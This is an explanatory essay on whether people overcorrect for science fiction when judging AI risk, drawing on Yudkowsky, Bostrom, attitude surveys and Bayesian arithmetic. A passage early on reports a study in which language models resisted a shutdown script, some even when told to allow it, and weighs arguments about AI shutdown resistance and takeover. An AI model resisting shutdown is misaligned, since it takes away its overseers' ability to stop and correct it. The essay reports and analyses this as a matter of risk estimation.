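# Overcorrecting for science fiction when estimating how AI could fail

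## What it means to overcorrect for fiction

Overcorrecting for science fiction is a possible error in judging the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). It happens when someone suspects that films and novels have made an AI disaster seem more likely than it is, and lowers their estimate too much in response. The opposite error, taking a story as a guide to the future, is much better known. Psychologists have studied how people correct for unwanted influences since at least the 1980s, but mostly in judgments about things like job candidates and likable speakers, and there is little direct evidence about AI fiction.

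Suppose a hospital manager has to estimate the chance that, in the next five years, an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks by itself) will keep working after staff have ordered it to shut down. Her first estimate is 30%. Then she realizes she has been picturing HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills most of the crew after two of them plan to disconnect it. She reminds herself that HAL is fictional and lowers her estimate to 5%. These figures are invented, but they are enough to define the terms.

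She is estimating the probability of a *failure mode*, a particular way in which an AI system can go wrong, with its cause and its effect. HAL's story is a *fictional precedent*, a story that depicts an outcome like the one in question. Her cut from 30% to 5% is a *discount*, a lowering of an estimate because she suspects fiction raised it. Whether the discount is the right size depends on what she would have said had she never encountered HAL or anything like him, which nobody can observe. Suppose she would have said 20%. Then fiction added 10 points and she took off 25, which is *overcorrection*. If she had stopped at 25%, some of HAL's influence would still be in her answer, which is *undercorrection*. If she reads a report on shutdown tests next week, the 5% will be her *prior*, the probability she gives to something before weighing a particular piece of evidence. She will then be less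 worried after reading the report than if she had started at 20%.

She may have a reason for choosing 5% rather than 15%. If not, the figure probably comes from the everyday picture of AI as software that helps a lot and sometimes gets a date wrong. The *benign default* is the expectation, held without an argument for it, that AI will remain a useful tool with minor faults.

A low risk estimate alone does not show that someone has assumed AI is benign by default. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives reasons to doubt that current arguments show AI systems would resist shutdown when a catastrophe is at stake. A standard argument is that staying switched on helps a system reach almost any goal, so systems with many different goals will tend to avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that a system may have several goals, including respect for human preferences, and that a catastrophe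 would itself prevent many goals from being achieved.

In the most comprehensive test of whether models resist shutdown, researchers gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The three most capable models managed to carry on between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later removed the behaviour from three leading models by telling them how to comply. Thorstad accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, but denies that we can learn much about catastrophic situations from one study of a harmless task. If someone reaches a low estimate of the risk through this reasoning, others can check the steps.

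When people publicly discount an estimate because it resembles science fiction, it is more often someone else's estimate than their own. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Drezner quotes in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, divided the AI safety community into people with potentially addressable concerns about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". In *Facing AI extinction* (New Scientist, 2023), an AI researcher with ten years in the field complained that colleagues had been too quick to dismiss outsiders' worries as science fiction. The researcher blamed several rounds of hype that had come to nothing, and said that by 2012 most people in the field had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. These remarks are evidence that people discount worries about AI as science fiction, but to establish that they overcorrect,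 we would also need to know what the same people would have believed if there had been no films about killer robots.

### Yudkowsky on fictional evidence

People who argue for discounting films usually cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. According to LessWrong's *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky coined that phrase in a 2003 talk. The full argument is in Yudkowsky (2007), *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. It starts from the nuisance that, more than half the time when Yudkowsky brought up advanced AI, the first thing people mentioned was the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots.

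Yudkowsky argues that storytellers, even diligent ones, are not forecasting. They have to entertain, which skews people's expectations in a way the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls *good-story bias*. A reader who corrected for this bias would still go wrong, because a story contains no probabilities. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which a hero boarding an alien ship has a 30% chance of carrying a titanium sword, a 20% chance of carrying an iron crowbar and a 45% chance of carrying a black discus. Novelists can't write like that because they have to choose one weapon and one hero at every turn and can't say "I don't know".

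The most important argument for the hospital manager is about how people choose which possibilities to consider. In Yudkowsky's sense, a bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. Someone who opens a discussion by asking whether AI will put humans into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has picked what Yudkowsky calls a 100-bit proposition, which is one possibility among 2<sup>100</sup>, or roughly a 1 followed by thirty zeros. It would take 98 bits of evidence to narrow those possibilities to four that included the capsules, and only a handful more to make the capsules nearly certain. Almost all the evidence is therefore needed to narrow the possibilities, and people who start from the film skip that step.

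The same arithmetic limits what anyone can learn by rejecting the film. If the capsules are one possibility in 2<sup>100</sup>, ruling them out leaves nearly all the possibilities open. "It won't be like *The Matrix*" is almost certainly true but gives almost no information about AI. The manager therefore has a good reason to stop consulting HAL, but that reason alone doesn't justify going to 5%.

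According to Yudkowsky, people seem to treat the Terminator films as something that happened on another planet much like Earth, a case from history that might repeat itself. He does not think viewers believe the films are real, since nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the films' nuclear war. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), an earlier draft chapter, describes this as a mix of two known effects, the *availability heuristic* and *anchoring*. The availability heuristic is judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Anchoring is starting from a number or image one has just encountered and not moving far enough from it. The experiments behind both effects concern other subjects, and for films about AI Yudkowsky relies on conversations and on the questions journalists ask.

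Correcting for fiction doesn't require dismissing every scenario that resembles a film. The 2007 essay lists "making a deliberate effort to avoid absurdity bias" among the steps for finding possibilities worth considering. Absurdity bias is the habit of ruling things out because they sound strange, and Yudkowsky wrote a separate essay about it, *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*. In 1913, accusers charged the radio pioneer Lee de Forest with fraud, citing as "absurd" his promise that a human voice would soon cross the Atlantic. Yudkowsky claims that over the last few centuries, people who cried "absurd" would have predicted better by saying "I don't know".

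Commenters on the essay thought this too strong, and they have a point, because the strange things that came true are a hand-picked sample. One recalled a list of predictions from 1900 of which perhaps half had turned out well. Another offered a narrower argument that avoids this objection. Suppose that calling something absurd means giving it a 1% chance, and one such call in ten is wrong. Compared with a forecaster who says 10% each time, someone who says 1% gains a factor of about 2.4 in accuracy across the nine correct calls but loses a factor of ten on the one miss. Slight overconfidence near zero can therefore greatly reduce accuracy, and a heavy discount tends to push people's estimates there.

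The forum post *Current AI harms are also sci-fi* argues that anyone who dismissed every idea found in science fiction would have dismissed predictive policing too, since in a 1958 story officials put a man under house arrest for a crime that a computer has predicted. A commenter replied that people who call an outcome "science fiction" usually mean that nothing outside fiction points to it, that no well-understood phenomena would lead to it, and that anyone who finds it credible has probably taken a story as a guide. This is a stronger argument than dismissing an idea because it appears in fiction, but it rests on a claim about the evidence. The shutdown tests therefore bear on it directly, and each result of that kind weakens it, however much the result resembles a film.

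### Two benchmarks

So far the manager's discount has had one standard to meet, the 20% she would have given without the films. Work on correction commonly uses a standard of this sort. Models of rational thinking, as *Overcorrection* (2004), a law journal article, puts it, assume that people who take in a piece of information and then subtract it will return to where they started. (In the studies that the article surveys, they tend to overshoot.)

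A second standard is what the evidence supports. By this standard, the goal is a *realistic prior*, an estimate based on mechanisms, tests, incidents and comparable cases, whether or not it resembles a story. The two standards can lead to very different judgments of the same estimate. Suppose the evidence on hospital agents supports 8%. The manager's 5% is an overcorrection by the first standard, but it is only 3 points too low, while removing exactly HAL's influence would have left her at 20%, which is 12 points too high. If the evidence instead supports 40%, someone who undercorrects and stops at 25% is closer than someone who gets all the way back to 20%.

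There is also little reason to think that someone who had never seen a science fiction film would estimate the risk correctly. In *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* (2010), a reply to Yudkowsky, Wei Dai argues that fiction supplies little evidence but can supply insight. A main form of insight is a hypothesis that one had never considered and that deserves more than a negligible probability. A perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power would not need this help because it would already have considered every hypothesis, but people have not. A manager who had never heard of HAL might never have asked whether a machine could carry on after an order to stop, and her estimate "without the fiction" would then be low because she had not considered the possibility.

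An experiment that compares people who have seen a film with people who have not can reveal overcorrection without showing that anyone is wrong about AI. Comparing people's expectations with recorded incidents can show that they are wrong about AI, but not whether films contributed to the error. Showing that a discount for fiction has made someone's view of AI worse requires both kinds of evidence.

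### Whether AI fails, and how

The question "Will an AI system resist shutdown?" combines whether AI fails badly at all with how it fails, and a discount for fiction can affect estimates of both. HAL resists to survive and finish its mission, and it kills people to do so. The models in the shutdown test kept working on their maths problems. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since the researchers had told them to complete a task and had given them no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. Both cases count as resisting shutdown, but they are different failure modes, and the film is a poor guide to the second.

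Doubts about a film's details should count heavily against the film's own version of events. A film about AI contains a great many details, and each one can only make the story less probable, though people often feel that details make a story more likely. Yudkowsky cites an experiment at a forecasting congress in which one group of professional analysts rated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A different group rated the chance of the same suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave higher figures.

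AI could fail badly by any one of many routes, and people tend to underestimate the probability that at least one of many possible events will happen. Yudkowsky's example is seven independent events with a 10% chance each, which give a 52% chance that at least one occurs. If one of the seven is the film's scenario and we rule it out, the total falls only to 47%. A manager who concludes that nothing like HAL will ever exist should change her mind a great deal about how AI might fail but only slightly about whether it will. If she sharply lowers her overall estimate, she overcorrects, because her grounds for ruling out HAL give her little reason to doubt that AI could fail in other ways.

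Reassuring arguments can also rely on too many details. Yudkowsky warns against arguments that a technology is safe because A, B, C, D and E all hold, when the failure of any one would be enough to cause disaster. If seven independent safeguards must all work and each has a 90% chance of working, the chance that they all will is only 48%. The assumption that AI will turn out fine rarely gets this scrutiny, mostly because people seldom spell out what would have to go right.

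### The hypothesis and its rivals

The first part of the hypothesis is that people who suspect films have inflated their fears about AI discount those fears so heavily that their estimate of the risk ends up lower than it would have been without the films. The second part is that they then settle on the assumption that AI is benign instead of a realistic prior. The second part does not follow from the first, because a person might overcorrect and then look at the test results.

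One rival view is that people undercorrect for fiction. Yudkowsky expects this, based on evidence of anchoring. In one experiment, subjects watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations member countries were African. The median estimate was 25 percent among those whose wheel stopped at 15 and 45 percent among those whose wheel stopped at 65, although they believed the wheel was random. Instructions to avoid the influence helped little or not at all. Yudkowsky suggests that a whole book or television show could have an even larger effect.

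Another rival hypothesis is that people correct by about the right amount. General psychology does not rule this out, but it does not rule out much else either. In a 1994 survey that Econlib (2010) quotes, the psychologists Wilson and Brekke found studies in which awareness of a bias removed it, and others in which people adjusted too little, too much, or not at all.

The last rival explanation is that fiction hardly matters, and that people get their expectations of AI from the products they use, the news, or their general trust in technology. But if films had not changed the manager's estimate, any discount for them would be an overcorrection, and people do sometimes correct for influences that were never there. Petty, Wegener and White (1998), in *Flexible correction processes in social judgment*, found that when a speaker's likability had made no difference to an audience, asking people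 to correct for it made the dislikable speaker more persuasive than the likable one. So weak effects of fiction would not refute the hypothesis unless people who say "that's just *Terminator*" also leave their estimates unchanged and are only naming a doubt they already had.

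## How far fiction shifts people's views of AI

In the invented example, the hospital manager took 25 points off her estimate to correct for HAL, which had added only 10. If films actually add a point or two to such estimates, almost any deliberate discount will be too large, but if they add 40, hers was too small. To judge a correction, we need some idea of the size of the bias. That is hard to get for AI fiction because most researchers have asked people whether they support or oppose a technology, and very few have asked for a probability.

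### How a story could change an estimate

One way fiction shifts people's views is through the availability heuristic. No AI agent at the manager's hospital has ever ignored an order to stop, so the example that comes to mind is HAL. Drezner argues that fiction has an advantage on questions about the end of the world, because history offers so few cases of a new technology threatening it. Journalists also keep reminding readers of the fictional examples. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, recalls in MIT Media Lab's *How new science fiction could help us improve AI* that in the early days "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it".

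Availability can take effect after a single film, while *cultivation* takes years. George Gerbner and Larry Gross proposed in 1976 that people who repeatedly watch the same kinds of scene on television come to believe that the world is like that. *Optimus Primed* (Banks, 2020) describes how this might happen with robots. Someone who keeps seeing silver, humanoid robots on screen comes to think of robots as silver and humanoid. If those robots are often violent, the viewer also links violence to those traits. The viewer then expects a real silver robot to be violent, even though it has given no sign of violence.

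A third possibility is *narrative transportation*, which means becoming so absorbed in a story that you lose distance from it. Absorbed viewers argue less with what the story implies and may connect the things in it with their own lives. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues tested part of this on 56 people from introductory social science classes. They randomly assigned 29 of them to watch *Robot & Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief befriends his service robot. The other 27 watched a film about journalists and the inventor of a time machine. Those who saw the robot film had a clearer idea afterwards of what a humanoid robot is. People with a clearer idea felt more connection between such robots and themselves, and those who felt that connection were more willing to buy or use one. The pattern was still there two weeks later.

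This is a real experiment with a whole film, which is rare in this field. But it randomized only which film people saw, so the later links in the chain are correlations, and with fewer than 30 people per film, it could reliably detect only a large difference. Appel and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that gives some reason to expect weaker effects from science fiction than from other stories. Readers used information from a fantastic story to answer questions about the real world, but less often than they used information from an everyday one. They may have kept some of what they read separate from their knowledge of the real world.

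If *Robot & Frank* had any effect, it made people friendlier to robots. These accounts don't imply that fiction must frighten people. A kind robot can be as memorable as a cruel one, and cultivation depends on a consistent message, which is hard to find in a genre that includes both Skynet (the defence system that tries to exterminate humanity in the Terminator films) and the friendly robot WALL-E.

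### Viewers and non-viewers

Many people believe that films have shaped their view of AI. In *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* by Santos, Silva and colleagues (2023), 113 of 121 respondents reported at least some influence, and 16 of them chose "extremely influenced". Some respondents came from science fiction forums and some were the researchers' own contacts, so fans were probably over-represented. In a student survey by Negi (2026), 67.5% called science fiction films a primary influence on their views.

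These answers are weak evidence that films changed anyone's mind, since respondents cannot know what they would have thought without the films. They are better evidence that respondents hold what psychologists call a *naive theory of bias*, a belief about which way, and how far, an influence has moved their own judgement. People who discount their fears because of films must first hold such a belief, and it seems to be common.

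Following the same people over time helps test whether the belief is right. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) interviewed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. This was more than two years before ChatGPT, so the opinions are dated, but the link between viewing and opinion is still informative. Each person received a score from 0 (strongly opposed) to 4 (strongly supportive) based on three questions about developing AI, funding it publicly and banning it. Respondents also reported how often they watched science fiction, in four steps from less than a few times a month to nearly every day.

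Viewing did not predict a change in support. Each step up the viewing scale went with a change of 0.02 points in AI's favour, with a standard error of 0.03. That adds up to 0.06 points between the lightest and heaviest viewers, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 points against AI to 0.2 points in its favour. The standard deviation of the scores was about one point, so if heavy viewers did turn against AI over those six months, the shift was small. Following technology news predicted a larger change, about 0.3 points between the extremes.

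Because this analysis holds people's March opinions constant, it can't detect any effect films had on those opinions before March, and most adults first saw HAL or the Terminator long before 2020. The March scores do include that older influence. In those scores, heavy viewers were also slightly more favourable to AI than light viewers, by about 0.12 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who already like technology may also choose to watch more science fiction, which could hide any tendency of the films to make viewers more afraid of AI.

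Brewer and colleagues also asked people what "artificial intelligence" first brought to mind, which is close to a direct test of availability. Of the 1,936 respondents, 11% named something from science fiction, but only 35 people named the Terminator or Skynet, and ten named HAL or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Another 554 mentioned robots, and some of them may have had a film robot in mind. Thirteen percent gave a fear, such as AI taking over, surveillance or lost jobs, but only 1% gave both a fear and a fictional AI. Frequent viewers were more likely to name fiction but no more likely to name a fear. People who named fiction supported AI about as much as everyone else, so a film can be the first thing someone thinks of without making them more hostile to AI.

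An average near zero can hide effects that cancel out, and the same data show signs of this. Among people who regularly followed technology news, the statistical model predicted a score of 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for people who did not watch it. Among fans, though, those who often talked about technology with friends and family scored 1.77, against 2.65 for those who never did. The researchers suggest that people may find menacing robots more interesting to talk about than helpful ones. These gaps are large, but they compare extreme groups. Across the whole sample, all the combinations they tested explained less than one additional percent of the variation in people's opinions.

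### Excitement and fear

Science fiction may also raise enthusiasm for technologies that it often shows going wrong. In February 2024, 1,015 American adults answered questions about uploading human minds to computers and about terraforming, or making other planets habitable. On a five-point scale, the heaviest viewers of science fiction were almost a full point more supportive of mind uploading than the lightest, and about half a point more supportive of terraforming. They were more supportive of uploading even though *Black Mirror* has episodes in which people keep uploaded minds as servants or electrocute one repeatedly. Viewers who felt more absorbed in science fiction were also more likely to think people would develop both technologies. Since everyone answered only once, we can't tell whether watching science fiction made people more enthusiastic or whether enthusiasts chose to watch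 more of it. Neither technology is AI in the ordinary sense, so the result applies only loosely to views of AI.

Even so, it points to an effect that questions about support would not detect. An estimate of the risk of an AI disaster combines the chance that someone builds a machine capable of causing one with the chance that the machine then does so. Fiction might raise people's estimate of the first without changing the second. Suppose a fan puts the first at 60% instead of 40%, and the second at 25% either way. Their estimate of disaster rises from 10% to 15%, even though they are no more suspicious of machines and may be looking forward to them.

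In *Great Expectations?*, Horstmann and Krämer (2019) surveyed 433 people online about real robots and 25 fictional ones. Respondents with more exposure to robots, especially fictional ones, tended to think robots were more capable. Those who thought robots were more capable also tended to expect them to play a larger part in daily life.

Horstmann and Krämer also found a link with fear, and their survey questions were more directly about failure than most. Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as "Robots will try to free themselves from humans" on a scale from 1 to 5. The average across these statements was 2.62, slightly toward disagreement. People who remembered more of the robots that respondents saw as bad, such as HAL, Ultron and the Terminator, expected more trouble from real ones. The researchers write that knowing such characters increases these expectations. A single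 survey can't establish that, because people who already worry about robots may remember HAL better.

How people feel about robot characters may matter more than how many they know. Banks asked 410 Americans to name robot characters from memory and then showed them a video of a real humanoid robot. The number of characters people named did not predict how they judged the real robot, but this is weak evidence because the reported statistics imply that only 49 people entered the analysis, too few to detect a modest effect. People who remembered their characters as good and sympathetic trusted the real robot somewhat more and were more willing to work with it. This relationship was also weak, with the two sets of ratings sharing about 7% of their variance.

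The clearest sign that fiction makes people more hostile to AI comes from devoted fans' views on autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human deciding to kill. In an experiment published in 2018, which they summarize on the website Good Authority, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans about these weapons. Half the sample first reported which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several featuring killer robots, and the other half reported this afterwards. Calling the weapons "killer robots" didn't change opinion overall, and neither did the early reminder of the films. People who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more, but the early reminder strengthened opposition only among the most dedicated fans.

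Since the researchers controlled the order of the questions, the stronger reaction among reminded fans is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation between viewing and opinion. But it comes from a small part of the sample, and such results are more likely to be flukes than results from the whole sample. Opposing a weapon is also different from expecting it to fail, since someone might oppose autonomous weapons because they expect them to work. When Young and Carpenter asked people for their reasons, most gave moral, philosophical or tactical ones, and few mentioned science fiction.

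### Skynet and the finite pool of worry

The philosophical case against films is stronger than the case from surveys. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) apply the sociologist Max Weber's concept of charisma to threats. Weber used the word for the quality that leads people to treat someone as if they had superhuman powers. In their view, Skynet has charisma, while climate change, which can look like bad weather and bumpy flights to people in rich countries, has very little.

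They combine this with the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry". If attention to one danger leaves less for others, a captivating threat does damage even if it never happens. On their account, worry about Skynet leaves people with less worry for climate change and for duller consequences of AI, such as lost jobs and the electricity used to train models.

Agar and Vilaça distinguish *intrinsic* causes of a change in worry, which are new evidence about the threat, from *extrinsic* causes, which change how much people worry without giving them any evidence. *The Last of Us*, a television series in which a fungus destroys civilization, was an extrinsic cause that led viewers to wonder whether a real fungus could do the same. A scientific paper documenting that the fungus had begun to infect mice would be an intrinsic cause. Agar and Vilaça conjecture that the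 rise in concern about superintelligence (AI that greatly surpasses people in every respect) since ChatGPT is partly intrinsic, because the technology improved, and partly due to films.

That seems likely enough, but it does not follow that people worry too much. To show that, we would need to know how much worry the threat deserves, which depends on how likely it is and how soon it might come. Agar and Vilaça say they "offer no such analysis here," yet they conclude that people tend to overestimate how much worry the threat deserves. Their own discussion of climate films shows why this conclusion does not follow. They accept that a film with no new evidence in it could bring worry about the climate closer to the right level if people had been worrying too little. The same could be true of a film about AI.

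There are some reasons to think the Skynet scenario itself is far-fetched. For example, a language model trained on text from the internet is unlikely to find the launch codes for America's nuclear weapons there. This objection is sensible, but it applies only to that scenario.

The claim about a finite pool is easier to test, at least within the subject of AI. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, researchers showed people headlines about AI as a threat to human survival and found no drop in concern about the harms it already does. Worry about AI might still compete with worry about the climate, but that claim now needs its own evidence. The remedy that Agar and Vilaça propose doesn't depend on the pool. They want people from many cultures to imagine a much wider range of threats before anyone decides how much concern each deserves. Skynet would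 then be one threat on a longer list, and nobody would have to guess how much to discount it.

According to a legal version of the case against films, decades of murderous machines on screen have encouraged the public to see AI in a negative light, and policymakers should apply something like a discount for this distortion before they adopt a pause in AI development, a moratorium or a licensing agency. Some of the supporting reasons are unrelated to films. A moratorium might be hard to lift because people tend to prefer the status quo, and licensing might hold back innovation. Legislators can weigh those drawbacks directly, but they would need to know how far films have moved opinion, and in which direction, to account for their influence. The American panel offers little support for assuming a large shift towards fear, and a legislator who assumed one might dismiss worries that people hold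 for other reasons.

### From attitudes to probabilities

An obvious experiment would be to show some people a film about AI going wrong and others an unrelated film, then ask everyone how likely a particular AI failure is. Nobody appears to have published one in 2025 or 2026. Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed young adults about science fiction and the future of AI, and in *Envisioning AI futures* they still describe the effects of such stories on ordinary people's expectations as under-researched.

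The closest recent work uses non-fiction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which AI experts read one of four randomly assigned passages. One was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future, and another was a news article about AI that didn't discuss extinction. The survey experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) included a "Doomsday" group, who read articles about severe, large-scale risks. Similar designs would work well for fiction, but we can't assume that these results apply to it. A reader who becomes more worried after an expert's argument may have learned something, whereas people know that the events in *2001* are invented.

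*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how far people's estimates moved after they heard arguments about AI as a threat to human survival. The average probability that 89 attendees at a public event at Harvard gave for such a catastrophe rose by 6 percentage points, and 54 of them did not change their answer at all. It would be a little surprising, then, if a film that the hospital manager saw years ago had added 25 points to her estimate. This is a rough comparison, since the attendees chose to come, many already knew the arguments, and films have repeated the same ideas for decades.

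The best available estimate is that watching more science fiction has an average effect close to zero on people's general attitudes to AI, perhaps slightly in AI's favour, though dedicated fans may be really hostile. There is no direct estimate of its effect on the probabilities people assign. If that effect is similarly small, someone who subtracts even 5 points to allow for films will usually subtract too much.

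All these studies could understate the effect, because they compare people who watch more with people who watch less, and hardly anyone in the countries studied has avoided these stories entirely. In a 2016 CBS News survey cited in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*, and many of those 19% must have picked up the plots from jokes and headlines. If the Terminator has made a whole society a little more afraid of AI, light and heavy viewers will share that fear, and comparing them won't reveal the effect. An experiment with a new film would have the same problem. The control group would already know about killer robots, so the experiment could measure only the effect of one more film, which is probably much smaller than the effect of the first.

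A small average effect also doesn't determine how much any one person should subtract from their estimate. Growing up with HAL may lead one viewer to overestimate the risk from AI, while growing up with WALL-E may lead another to underestimate it. If both subtract 10 points to correct for science fiction, the first may end up closer to the estimate they would have made without the films, but the second moves further away.

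## How much a fictional precedent should change an estimate

So far the discounts for fiction have been subtractions, such as 25 points for HAL or 10 for science fiction in general. Subtraction works badly for probabilities because it treats a fall from 60% to 50% as the same size as a fall from 11% to 1%, and because taking 10 points from an estimate of 8% gives a negative number. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a probability in response to evidence, uses multiplication instead. To apply it, we have to decide what a film is evidence of.

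### The arithmetic of a discount

The rule is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. In this form, Bayes' rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times as probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true as it is if the claim is false. A ratio of 4 multiplies the claim's odds by 4, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

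Suppose an insurer has to estimate the chance of a serious AI disaster at one of the hospitals she covers. If she had never seen a film about AI, she would have said 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Films have raised her estimate to 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, so they have multiplied her odds by about 3.9. If the films gave her no evidence about real AI, she should divide her odds by 3.9, which returns her estimate to 10%.

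Now suppose she goes down to 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. That multiplies her previous odds of 1 to 9 by about 0.18. Removing the influence of the films can't justify this step, because she had already removed all of it at 10%. She needs evidence against the disaster, and all she has is the fact that storytellers have depicted it. She is therefore giving that fact a likelihood ratio of 0.18, which assumes that storytellers depict false scenarios about 5.4 times as readily as true ones. The hospital manager, who went to 5% when she would have said 20% without HAL, has to assume a ratio of about 4.75 to 1.

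Nobody seems to have shown anything like this. The closest thing to a track record for science fiction comes from Holden Karnofsky, who asked the research group Arb to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. But Arb took the predictions only from their essays, interviews and other nonfiction, and deliberately left out their stories. Karnofsky reports in *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022) that Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time, which he thought respectable for casual guesses about events at least 30 years away. The writer Dan Luu also reviewed past predictions in detail and concluded that futurists' record is quite bad, according to the forum post *Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*.

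How much a fictional precedent should change an estimate depends on the likelihood ratio, which can't be calculated from the share of stories that came true alone. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scenarios will happen, and novelists write about 100 of the 1,000, including 10 that will happen. The novelists covered 20% of the scenarios that will happen (10 of 50) and 9.5% of those that won't (90 of 950), so the likelihood ratio is about 2.1. In this example, appearing in a novel raises a scenario's probability from 5% to 10%, though it still probably won't happen. To find the real ratio, someone would also have to count the scenarios that novelists ignored.

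In Scientific American's *Science Fiction*, a writer of the genre argues that most of its successful predictions come true by accident. If storytellers choose scenarios without regard to whether they will happen, a fictional precedent has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the insurer should stay at 10% rather than apply a heavy discount.

### Good-story bias

Storytellers might still have a reason to favour false scenarios. In *Existential Risks*, a survey of threats that could destroy intelligent life from Earth or permanently ruin its prospects, Bostrom (2002) points out that much of what people hear about the future comes from fiction. If fiction shapes which futures seem realistic, people will overrate scenarios that make a good story and underrate dull ones, a tendency called *good-story bias*. Bostrom asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning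 and with no other civilization taking its place. That may be much more probable than human heroes defeating an army of robots, but it would be less entertaining to watch.

The story that fiction leads people to overrate is one in which humanity wins. Bostrom notes elsewhere that fiction seems to favour happy endings, with *Dr. Strangelove* and the novel *On the Beach* among the exceptions. Correcting for the influence of films therefore means becoming somewhat less confident that humanity would win, as well as somewhat less afraid of robots. Bostrom concludes that this correction would move probability from dramatic disasters to dull ones, and might raise the total probability of disaster.

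Bostrom offers this as a supposition and doesn't measure the bias. Still, anyone who lowers the probability of a film's scenario has to raise the probability of some other outcome. Which outcome they raise matters a great deal, and a single estimate doesn't show it.

Suppose someone gives a robot war a 6% chance, a gradual loss of control over AI 3%, a sudden catastrophic technical failure 1%, and no catastrophe 90%. They then decide that films have inflated their estimate for the robot war and cut it to 2%, which leaves 4 percentage points to reassign. The table shows two ways to reassign them, with rounded figures.

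| Outcome | Before the discount | All other outcomes gain in proportion | Only the duller failures gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot war | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| Gradual loss of control | 3% | 3.1% | 6% |
| Sudden failure | 1% | 1.0% | 2% |
| No catastrophe | 90% | 93.8% | 90% |
| Any catastrophe | 10% | 6.2% | 10% |

If the other outcomes grow in proportion, nearly all of the 4 points go to "no catastrophe" because it was already so large, and the total risk falls by more than a third. If the points go to the duller failures, the total risk stays the same. For the total to rise, as Bostrom thinks it might, the duller failures would have to gain more points than the robot war loses. That could happen if films had also made people too confident of winning, in which case the estimate for "no catastrophe" should drop to, say, 88%.

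The right correction depends on whether films raised the total estimate or only changed how it was divided. Suppose someone took the 10% total from a survey of experts, then assigned 4 points to a robot war because films led them to picture that when they might have pictured something slower. Those points belong to the duller failures. Moving them to "no catastrophe" would be an error, because the films never affected the total. Someone else might have started with a total of about 6%, based on ordinary software failures, and added the robot war after seeing *The Terminator*. Films did raise that person's total, so most of the 4 points should go back to "no catastrophe".

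A similar choice arises when someone learns something new about the robot war itself. If governments agreed to ban armed robots and kept to the ban, a robot war would be less likely, but we would have learned little about whether AI could fail in other ways, so the probabilities of the other outcomes should rise roughly in proportion to their current sizes. But suppose the danger comes from a system with badly chosen goals, which would use force if it could and patient manipulation if it couldn't. Ruling out force would leave those goals in place, so much of the probability should move to the gradual loss of control.

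Films might also have inflated estimates of all three failures. If science fiction makes people more confident that someone will build very capable machines, as some of the survey evidence hints, a correction should lower the estimates for the gradual and sudden failures too, and "no catastrophe" should gain more than 4 points. So a shift towards benign outcomes is sometimes correct, but it requires a reason to think that films raised estimates of the overall risk. "That's just a film plot" is only a reason to doubt that plot. People who have never listed the duller failures will probably make the shift anyway, because they have no other outcome to move the points to.

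### Resemblance to fiction as a warning sign

Some sceptics go further than correcting for bias and treat resemblance to science fiction as a reason to doubt a claim. The AI researcher David Krueger listed this among eight rules of thumb that count against worrying about an AI takeover. According to the entry "It's straight out of science fiction", the concern came from Hollywood rather than AI researchers, and science fiction starts from entertaining premises rather than what technology can realistically do. Other entries are that a researcher's own AI systems are "dumb as doorknobs", that past prophets of technological doom were wrong, and that extreme predictions rarely come true.

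Krueger wrote these rules from the point of view of someone who has barely encountered the arguments, and he doesn't endorse them as a final verdict. He thinks many such reactions rest on misunderstandings. He defends the rules because nobody has time to examine every alarming claim, and even hearing one out takes effort. A rule of thumb can help people choose which claims to hear without being accurate enough to set a probability. Krueger thinks researchers should not refuse to consider a well-made case from someone they respect.

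One senior AI safety researcher complained that some of the entries were deliberate straw men, since Krueger did not believe their assumptions. This criticism is fair for the science fiction entry, but there is a better argument for that entry, based on how ideas reach people.

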